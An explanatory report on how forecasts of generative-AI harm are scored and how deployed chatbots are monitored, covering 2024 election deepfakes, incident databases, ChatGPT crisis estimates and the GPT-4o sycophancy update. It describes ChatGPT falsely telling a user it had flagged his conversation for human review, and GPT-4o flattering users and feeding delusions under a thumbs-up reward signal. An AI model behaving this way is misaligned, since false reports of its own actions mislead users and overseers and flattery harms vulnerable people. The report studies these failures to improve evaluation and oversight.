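The forecast was hard to score because it gave no dates, rates or probabilities. It described what people could do with GPT-2. The propaganda that the partners produced with the model was enough to confirm that, but it did not show whether people would do it often enough to matter, which was the more important question.

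The later record suggests that predictions of harm from political propaganda did not come true. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed the evidence after the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They knew of no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with any language model, including LLaMA, which Meta released openly in 2023 and which is far more powerful than GPT-2. Their essay does not cover spam or phishing.

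### AI fakes in the elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are AI-generated pictures, videos or recordings of real people.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a *WIRED* magazine database of AI-generated political content in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently aimed to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

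They then estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. People also made many fakes with simpler methods, such as slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found seven of these "cheap fakes" for every AI-generated item. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

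The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a January phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the deception on that scale. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

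This evidence is enough to reject the prediction that a flood of deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but it does not show that deepfakes had no effect. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed, and would probably miss a fake that circulated in private messages. Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, although it started in September 2023. Neither list measures how many votes deepfakes changed. The cost comparison also treats each fake separately, but the difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars per fake matters much more to someone who wants 10,000 different ones.

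Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that 10,000 fakes would compete for the attention of the same people. They argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and that making it was never the difficult part. They had predicted this before the elections, so they were in effect judging their own forecast, though anyone can check how they classified the cases. They also say the argument about demand may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally good at reaching voters.

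Their verdict is about 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for the elections of 2025 or the US midterms of November 2026. Whether it is likely to hold depends on why the predicted flood did not come. Better software could soon make the verdict out of date if deepfakes were simply not good enough or cheap enough in 2024, but it should matter much less if the limit was people's appetite for misinformation.

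*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they want to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, the verdict could change even if the technology didn't, for example if a government stopped prosecuting people for fakes. A new count for the midterms would help to separate these explanations if it also counted cheap fakes and recorded whether the makers tried to hide their use of AI.

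### Scoring a harm that did not happen

A forecast that has not come true, like the warnings about the health chatbot, may have been wrong or early, or people may have prevented the harm by acting on it.

If a forecast of harm has no deadline, its defenders can always say that the harm is still to come. This defence becomes less convincing each time the tools improve and the harm still does not appear. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar warnings about political misinformation in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the models of 2023 were far stronger than GPT-2.

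It is harder to rule out that action on a warning prevented the harm. In an example with invented figures, an observer gives a warning about election fakes a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, the chance of serious disruption is 80 per cent when nobody acts and 20 per cent when governments and companies do. If it is unsound, the chance is 5 per cent either way. After a quiet election, the probability that the warning was sound falls to about 17 per cent if nobody acted, but only to about 46 per cent if governments and companies did. In the second case, the quiet election is very weak evidence against the warning.

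It is harder to measure how much harm a precaution prevented in an election than in a health chatbot, where the developer can rerun the old version and count the emergencies it would have missed. Nobody can rerun an election without the precautions, so the best substitute is to compare places or companies that took them with ones that did not. Late in the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election, while Perplexity did not. Comparing what voters learned from Perplexity with what they learned from the other two companies' chatbots would have given some idea of how much harm the restriction prevented.

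GPT-2 allows a rough comparison of this kind. Other organisations had released larger language models before OpenAI published the full GPT-2, and Meta later released a much more powerful one. If OpenAI's nine-month delay had been the only thing preventing a wave of machine-written propaganda, those models should have caused one. The warning therefore seems to have been wrong or early, rather than to have prevented the harm. Prevention is a more plausible explanation for why nobody copied the fake Biden call. Rules against deceptive calls already existed, the penalties were heavy and public, and *Generative Propaganda* suggests that such penalties influence people who make political content. But people may also not have copied the call because it did not seem to work.

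Forecasters could make their predictions easier to score by giving a deadline and two probabilities, one if people act on the warning and one if they don't. Only one of the two could be tested each time, but a forecaster who made many such predictions would build up a record on both.

### Harms that people foresaw and harms that they missed

OpenAI listed impersonation as a possible harm in 2019, and five years later the fake Biden call reached voters in New Hampshire. The *WIRED* database also contains four deepfake videos of politicians that criminals used for financial scams. OpenAI foresaw the harm but not the kind of model involved, because it was thinking of text and these fakes used cloned voices and video.

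The same list included mass persuasion of voters through machine-written misleading news and fake posts. Nobody had documented such persuasion by the end of 2024.

Openly artificial propaganda has caused harm that few people foresaw. In Indonesia, the presidential candidate Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, campaigned with AI-generated cartoons that made him look lovable, and he won. The warnings had been mainly about deception, but hardly anyone could have mistaken these cartoons for photographs, so the usual remedy of labeling AI-generated images would have told voters nothing new. Kapoor and Narayanan see the cartoons as a small step from older propaganda that would have been cheap to draw by hand, and some Indonesians would not call them a harm. But a researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes in the US had also been fairly effective at stirring up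 hostility between the parties, which they can do even if nobody believes they are real.

### Asking the public to imagine harm

One way to miss fewer harms is to ask more kinds of people what they expect. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news. The writers were ordinary news consumers, technology developers, and "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters, and each writer's main character had to belong to the writer's own group. The team collected 156 stories and kept 119, after dropping those that were off the subject or that a chatbot had probably written.

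The researchers sorted the harms in the stories into ten themes, from job losses to political manipulation. Some harms were missing from the expert lists used for comparison, especially the economic pressure on media workers and the moral choices that follow from it. In one story, a journalist must choose between using an unreliable AI system and doing his own, slower research. News consumers wrote much more than the other groups about harm to well-being, such as addiction and depression. No story mentioned AI's environmental harm, which experts often list, but the instructions had directed people's attention to the news.

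Two of the three groups worked in the media or in technology, so the study is partly a survey of practitioners. These two groups contributed much of the new material about pressure at work, which suggests that people are best at foreseeing the harms closest to their own lives.

For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnic groups. Participants read about an imaginary AI system and a much more capable successor five to ten years later. They listed possible uses and chose the one they thought AI would change most. They then described who would benefit, what harm could follow from misuse or failure, and what people would gain or lose if nobody developed that use. Finally, they said whether that use should be developed, and 83 per cent said yes.

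When participants considered misuse, 12.9 per cent mentioned manipulating people, 12.5 per cent misinformation and 12.2 per cent mental harm. Mun and colleagues write that regulators and academics had largely overlooked such psychological harms. Participants also mentioned a loss of trust in institutions, for example in doctors whose AI software makes mistakes. They said less than experts do about environmental costs and the workers who label training data.

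The harm people expected from not developing a use predicted their decision about it better than the harm they expected from developing it. A list of harms alone would therefore give a poor idea of what the public wants. Someone may expect a health chatbot to make serious mistakes and still want it because the alternative is no advice at all.

Neither study later checked which of the imagined harms had occurred. Kieslich and colleagues say they aim to describe plausible futures, not to predict, and their stories are set in 2028. Both methods can add harms to an evaluator's list, but they can't show how often those harms will happen. If 12 per cent of people mention mental harm, that measures how readily it comes to mind, which news coverage probably affects as much as experience does.

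### Simulating a policy with stories

Researchers can use the same kind of story to guess whether a law would help. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write stories set in the United States in 2029, each about one of the harms from the earlier European study. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the EU's rule on labelling AI-generated content were in force. It failed to produce usable stories for 11 of the 50 types of harm, including discrimination. That left 117 pairs of stories, which 234 Americans rated without knowing what the rule was meant to achieve in each case.

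The survey described the second story in each pair only as a rewritten version of the first, and half the raters saw the version with the rule before the one without it.

On a five-point scale, the average severity of the harm was 3.66 without the rule and 0.38 lower with it. The improvement was clear for politics, jobs and well-being, but not for education, security or social cohesion. Judging by the ratings, labels might slightly worsen media fatigue, the weariness that makes people turn away from the news.

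These ratings depend on how GPT-4 portrayed the effect of labels. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and all the readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. Raters found this version less severe, but GPT-4 had written it so that the policy worked. The human writers in the European study were more sceptical. Among the content creators, 34 per cent thought a labelling rule would be highly effective against the harm in their own story, and 29 per cent thought it would do nothing. Some compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packets, and others said malicious people would ignore the rule.

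Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to combinations of policies. They took three harms (political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news) and a list of remedies that members of the public had proposed for each. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in about two billion ways. The team therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations, scores them, mixes the best ones together with a few random changes, and repeats. The score was

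F = αM − βC + γD

Here M is the fall in perceived harm when a language model rewrites the stories with those remedies in place, C is the cost, and D is how much the public wants the remedies. The weights α, β and γ are how much a policymaker cares about each. A second language model, which the team had matched to human ratings, judged the harm. Its severity ratings on the test stories correlated at 0.79 with the average human rating, although people in the earlier study had agreed very little with one another.

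When the algorithm weighed only harm, it chose 11 remedies on average. Some were unworkable, such as making it illegal to misrepresent the facts with AI. With equal weights, it chose only one or two. This is partly because the formula adds up the remedies' costs but averages their popularity, so each extra remedy raises the total cost but may not raise the average popularity. The researchers rated the costs themselves.

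Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and they have not yet tried the method with policymakers. They offer it as a cheap way to decide which policies deserve a proper trial, at $60 to $180 per run. Researchers could test the method on a rule that some country adopted years ago, using a model whose training data end before the rule began, and compare the predicted fall in harm with the recorded fall.

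## Observation of systems in use

Checking a forecast requires a record of what happened. For generative AI, the two main kinds of record are developers' logs of what users typed and how the model replied, and databases of incidents that outside groups compile, largely from news reports. The logs cover nearly every conversation but rarely show what a user did next. The databases record harm, but they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and they don't count the people who used the system without trouble.

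### From a log to a correction

Suppose the health chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a week. The developer stores them and runs a classifier over them, often a smaller model that scores each conversation for a particular problem, such as a missed heart attack. A high score triggers an alert, and a reviewer reads the conversation and decides whether the reply was dangerous. If it was, someone can contact the patient, and engineers can change the chatbot to prevent the mistake. Contacting the patient helps only if the alert, the review and the call all happen within hours. Engineers have more time and can work from a sample, because a few dozen examples of a fault are usually enough to start repairing it.

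OpenAI uses automated tools to check ChatGPT prompts, replies and uploaded files. When they find a problem, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it occasionally bans an account. Users can also report conversations, and OpenAI reviews these reports using software and trained staff. If someone seems to be planning to hurt another person, OpenAI passes the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can now also name a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers find signs that the user is in danger.

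A classifier of this kind finds only the problems it was built to detect. In clustering, which is more open-ended, software summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and shows the groups to an analyst. If 400 parents had asked the health chatbot how to divide an adult tablet for a child, the analyst would see a group that nobody had thought to search for.

Anthropic's Clio tool reports on conversations in aggregate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) quotes Clio's developers on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Reporting on a group of three people with the same rare disease might identify them, while reporting on a group of 400 parents would not. A company can protect privacy by hiding every group below a certain size, but this also hides any fault that affects only a few people. Clio's developers add that the patterns they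 find may not apply to other AI systems, which have different abilities and users.

OpenAI also uses AI judges to check conversations for any way the model failed the user. The judges review millions of conversations in several languages, and users appeared not to have noticed some of the faults the judges found. This partly makes up for the lack of reports from patients who never learn that the chatbot misled them. But a judge sees only the conversation, so it could easily approve a sensible-sounding reply that told someone having a heart attack to go to bed.

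### Six kinds of monitoring and their obstacles

Rao and colleagues wrote their study for NIST, the US standards institute that ran the ARIA pilot. They divide monitoring into six kinds. The examples for the health chatbot are invented:

| Kind | What it checks | Example for the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How often it recognises a stroke, week by week |
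| Operational | Whether the service stays available | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good answers from it | Whether patients remember the advice correctly |
| Security | Whether people can attack or misuse it | Attempts to obtain advice on poisoning someone |
| Compliance | Whether it obeys laws and standards | Whether it deletes health data on time |
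| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people | Whether regular users stop seeing a doctor |

NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following their citations. Two reviewers then sorted what the participants said into themes. The result is good evidence of what people who monitor AI find difficult, but it does not measure how much harm their monitoring detects.

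Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues lends some support to this, since its participants often forgot conditions that the chatbot had mentioned.

Participants often did not know what to measure, or what to do once they had found an anomaly. Some said that different uses may need their own measures, which makes it hard to build standard monitoring tools. This complicates the governance-first argument of Berman and colleagues, who want to move effort to monitoring because harm depends on context. The choice of what to monitor also depends on context, so a hospital and a homework app need different detectors, thresholds and people to read the alerts.

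No single organisation sees the whole system. The company that trained a model may not know how a clinic uses it unless the clinic shares its data, and privacy law or a contract may forbid that. The clinic may know little about how the model was trained. Employers have no record of staff using chatbots through personal accounts. Suppliers add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, and competition discourages companies from slowing down. A better classifier would not remove these obstacles, because they come partly from the way the industry works.

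### Estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published one of the few estimates of psychological harm that are given as rates. It estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania (quoted by Santa Clara University). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of users might be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally, and that the same share show signs of planning or intending suicide. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the suicide estimate to 900 million users, which gives about 1.35 million people a week if the rate has stayed the same.

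These numbers are large enough to justify a serious response, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have had a psychotic episode without it, and some may have come to it for help. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites studies that put the share of the population prone to delusional thinking at 5 to 15 per cent. In the chat log, a crisis that began before the first message looks much the same as one that the chatbot caused.

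A weekly rate also leaves the number of people affected over a year very uncertain. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The actual number must be between these, and a company that can link a user's conversations over time could work it out.

The estimate is very sensitive to error because the condition is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one healthy user in 3,000, almost half of the 560,000 would be mistakes. It could also have missed many people who hid their symptoms or expressed them unusually. OpenAI trains and checks its models with detailed written guides to such conversations, and it acknowledges that events this rare are hard to measure. But it has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-related delusions, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation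 first published in the *Observer*. The members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being did not know how it had arrived at the figure.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI took the sample after August 2025, by which time it had replaced its default model with GPT-5. The new model flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions, so the estimate describes users of the improved product. It does not show how many people were in crisis that spring, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering, so nobody can use it to calculate how much the new model helped.

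OpenAI could not have produced a good figure for the spring at the time, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The *New York Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

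The emails support the case for open channels, but the harm was also predictable. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's language model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company had a prediction of what to monitor but did not act on it for years.

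### When nobody acts on a warning

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent nearly a month in May 2025 believing he had made a discovery on which the fate of the world depended. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcript of more than a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

When Brooks began to recover, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It told him it had sent the conversation to OpenAI and marked it for human review as a serious incident. It could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to the support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. A staff member explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote again and received general advice about the chatbot's mistakes, and a third attempt was no more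 successful. A chatbot's false claim to have reported a problem can be especially damaging to monitoring, because a user who believes the company already knows has less reason to complain.

OpenAI already had software that might have flagged the conversation. With MIT, it had developed and publicly released classifiers to detect replies that could feed a user's delusions or dependence. Adler later ran some of them on the transcript. According to Futurism, more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90 per cent told him that he was special. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* notes that these percentages come from a sample of 200 messages.

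Nothing suggests that OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time, so it appears to have left them unused rather than ignored their alerts. The classifiers would be useful only if they flagged far fewer messages in ordinary conversations, and one transcript is not enough to tell whether they do. A chatbot helping someone revise an essay, for example, may also agree with most of what the user says. The length of the conversation might have been an even simpler signal, since few people write a novel's worth of messages to a chatbot in a week.

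In another case, a lawsuit alleges that alerts did exist. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he killed himself in April 2025. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* describes his parents' claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. If the figure is right, the classifier repeatedly detected the risk, and the failure was in the company's arrangements for responding. Under its published policy that summer, OpenAI sent threats against other people to human reviewers but did not refer cases of self-harm to the police.

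In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a Canadian user's account for possible violent activity, and the company banned it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders decided that the messages were not a credible or imminent plan for serious violence, The Standard reports. In February 2026, according to the Canadian police, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

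Hindsight makes it easy to judge this decision too harshly. Many people write violent things to a chatbot, as fiction or in anger, and hardly any of them go on to kill. If one in 5,000 such users were planning an attack, a rule that reported them all to the police would report 4,999 people who were not planning one for each person who was. Still, the employees who read the messages disagreed about them, and nobody outside the company had a say in the decision. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would now refer such a case, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company could have tested different thresholds for referral on old cases before the attack.

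### The limits of human review

Reviewers are scarce compared with the number of alerts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. One former reviewer felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI's estimates suggest that 1.35 million people a week show signs of planning or intending suicide. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each case could read 480 in a 40-hour week, so an adequate team would need about 2,800 reviewers. This assumes the detector raises no false alarms, but when real cases are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them ten to one. Five minutes is also very little time to understand a conversation that has lasted for weeks.

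Companies pay people to read conversations for reasons other than safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. They would need different training to judge whether someone is suicidal, but the practice weakens any claim that people cannot read conversations on a large scale or that privacy rules it out. It may also make monitoring less effective, because users who think a stranger may read their messages may stop mentioning the symptoms that monitoring is meant to detect.

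Developers can avoid the shortage of reviewers by automating the response. ChatGPT, for example, refers people who mention suicide to a telephone helpline. It did this for Sophie Rottenberg, who told nobody else how ill she was and later killed herself. It is unclear whether she ever called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that somebody who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person. OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents whose children seem to be planning to harm themselves. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not reached parents. Because alerts can fail, developers have to test them before release and monitor them afterwards, as they would the chatbot.

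A correction to the model reaches all users at once and doesn't need a reviewer for each case. OpenAI has tried to correct one weakness, which is that danger can build up slowly without any single message looking alarming. Its newer models use short summaries of earlier warning signs when they reply. OpenAI reports that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a mistaken note about a user may sometimes carry over into later conversations. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. Monitoring revealed the weakness, but OpenAI still used predictive evaluation to decide whether the correction worked, and that evaluation didn't measure whether fewer people came to harm.

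### How a case enters an incident database

Logs rarely contain messages from people harmed by someone else's use of AI. A woman whose colleague uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of her may never have used the generator herself. Researchers mostly learn about such cases from public incident databases.

People submit cases to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, usually with a link to a news story, and an editor checks each case and decides whether it qualifies. The OECD's monitor collects and sorts its cases automatically. A typical entry, *Kenyan Content Moderators Traumatized While Training OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023), has a summary written by AI and a paragraph explaining why the event was labelled an incident or hazard.

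The moderators in that case suffered trauma, anxiety and depression from reading violent and sexual material, which they labelled so that ChatGPT could be made safer. The harm occurred during development, so no test of the finished chatbot could have revealed it, and a count limited to harm from systems in use would leave it out. Each database has its own rules about including such harm, so their totals are not comparable.

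Automatic collection can cover far more news than a few editors can read, but it makes more mistakes than they do and may count one event several times. Editors can review only what somebody submits, which tends to be what journalists have written about in languages the submitters read.

### Who suffers in the recorded incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, drawn from the two databases that editors review. They left out the OECD monitor because it collects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition.

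Two of the researchers classified each case by the type of output, the harm, the people who suffered it and the failures that led to it. They practised together on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest separately, and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Their list has 41 kinds of harm and 14 kinds of failure. One kind of harm, the overburdening of ecosystems, was not in the earlier lists they consulted, so even a study of past cases can add to an evaluator's list.

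Most of the incidents arose from how people used the system rather than from a technical fault, and deliberate misuse was common. Most also harmed someone other than the user. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which the user was usually the one harmed. The difference makes sense because loan-scoring software can do little damage beyond the loan, while a cloned voice or fake picture can affect anyone. However, the earlier analysis used a language model to classify the incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

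The classification involved some guesswork. When a report did not say whether any harm had occurred, the researchers recorded the worst outcome they considered plausible. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the dog could have recovered, so the researchers treated the decision as a mistake. They also recorded at most two harms per case, choosing the most severe. Both rules make the collection look more serious than a list of confirmed harms would.

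The finding that outsiders suffer most is probably more reliable than any count of a particular harm, but how cases reach the databases affects it too. A fake video of a politician is public, so it is more likely to be recorded than a private conversation that leaves a user more isolated, which the user may not see as an incident.

### Recorded harms and safety tests

The usual safety tests are poorly suited to these incidents because they examine what a model says to its user. Neither the bias tests that Weidinger and colleagues surveyed nor OpenAI's deployment simulation covers the person who receives a phone call in a cloned voice or appears in a fake picture.

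Tests cover misuse when the request is plainly harmful. Benchmarks such as AdvBench, for example, measure whether a model refuses to help with a crime. But many harmful requests look innocent. The consultant behind the fake Biden call and the Californian candidate with laryngitis both needed software that would read a short message in a particular voice. Testing the output could not have distinguished the two uses, but asking for proof that the speaker had agreed to the cloning would have. Evaluators can test before release whether people can get round such a check.

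Incidents therefore help evaluators choose what to test, but dividing a testing budget in proportion to them would be a mistake. A developer who did so would spend nothing on a catastrophe that has not happened yet and would neglect slow harms. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and Li and colleagues point out that this excludes damage that accumulates over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking. Similarly, if regular users of the health chatbot gradually lost the habit of seeing a doctor, there would be no single event to report.

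### Why reports cannot give a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

R = N × h × r

The expected number of harm reports is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance that a use does harm and by the share of harmful cases that somebody reports. Suppose that reports about a chatbot triple in a year. If people use it twice as often, and press coverage has made each victim one and a half times as likely to come forward, the chatbot is as dangerous as before. If press coverage had instead declined and made victims less likely to come forward, the same number of reports could mean that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

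Counts of reported harm can also mislead when used to compare products. The *Observer*'s investigation counted at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging deaths or serious psychiatric harm, involving chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. None concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Yet when Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, tested five models on conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional, he found Grok 4.1 the most dangerous. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it would attract more lawsuits than a smaller rival even if it were much safer. A simple test before release can therefore be a better guide to which product is worse than a count of victims.

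The reporting share r can be very small, because people have to connect the harm with the AI before they can report it. The investigation describes Jim, a sign-maker in the west of England who began talking to Grok for hours a day and became psychotic in the spring of 2025. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because it kept him still, and doctors let him keep his devices in hospital. It took months for anyone to make the connection. Jim learned that others had had similar experiences only when he came across a news story about the Human Line, a support group that has since collected 376 cases from users of various chatbots.

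Dividing the support group's 376 by OpenAI's 560,000 users a week would not give a rate of harm, because a rate requires knowing how many people used a chatbot and how many of those same people were harmed. The support group has people who say they were harmed, but doesn't know how many others used the same chatbots. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, but has only possible signs of illness and no record of what happened to the users who showed them.

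For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration has collected reports of deaths, injuries and faults involving medical devices, which manufacturers are legally required to submit. The agency warns that nobody can calculate rates from these reports alone, because many events go unreported, a report does not prove that the device was to blame, and the number of times people used the device is unknown. Investigators can still use the reports to decide what to examine. If several reports describe similar failures in one model of insulin pump, for example, they can inspect the pumps or compare patients' medical records.

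AI incident reports can serve the same purpose, but following them up is harder. A hospital can usually identify the pump and keep it for inspection. A chatbot may have changed several times since the conversation, and only the developer has the old version and the full log. NIST's workshop participants complained that they did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

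Researchers can roughly estimate how many incidents the databases miss by comparing two of them. In a hypothetical example, one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 120 appear in both. The second database therefore contains 40 per cent of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, there are 500 in total. The method assumes that the two databases collect cases independently. In practice both rely heavily on the same newspapers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out people like Jim before he read the news, whose cases had no chance of entering either database.

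A better approach for the health chatbot would start with patients rather than reports. With their consent, a clinic could ask everyone admitted with a late-diagnosed heart attack, and a similar group of patients who had not had one, whether they had consulted a chatbot first. If chatbot use were much more common among the late-diagnosed patients, the clinic would have evidence of harm even if nobody had noticed it. The developer could then look up those patients' conversations to see what had gone wrong.

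## Case histories of failures after release

Researchers can learn from logs and incident databases that a fault reached the public, but seldom why the developer released the system with it or why the repair took so long. For that they have to reconstruct individual cases and ask whether anyone foresaw the harm, whether the developer tested for it, who noticed it, how long the correction took and what forced the developer to make it.

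### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The flattery came partly from the way OpenAI trains its models. After training a model on examples of good replies, the company has it write new ones, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this signal and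 several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it separately.

In OpenAI's checks, the finished update did well on fixed sets of test questions, and users in a small trial liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered sensitive topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some thought this one "felt" slightly off.

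None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not made any of this work part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting good test results and heeding the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal had rewarded. A model trained partly to win approval will probably win approval in a trial, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI could instead have described some obviously bad plans to the model and counted how often it praised them, which would have taken little effort and no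 real users.

OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early use and reading feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI's account mentions no pressure from a regulator or a court.

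User feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. A thumbs-up rates one reply, usually just after the user has read it, while someone who complains about a chatbot's personality has probably noticed a pattern over many replies. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

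Five days is fast, but many people used the model in that time. If the update had led one in 100,000 weekly users to make a seriously bad decision, about 5,000 people would have made one. OpenAI's two accounts include no estimate of the actual number.

Restoring the old version did not end the flattery that fed people's delusions. The strange emails to Sam Altman had arrived in March, before the update, and Allan Brooks's delusions came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. GPT-5 did not replace the old default model until August, so OpenAI took at least five months to correct the flattery, compared with five days for the update. The update was easier to fix because millions of people could notice a sudden change and OpenAI still had the previous version ready to restore.

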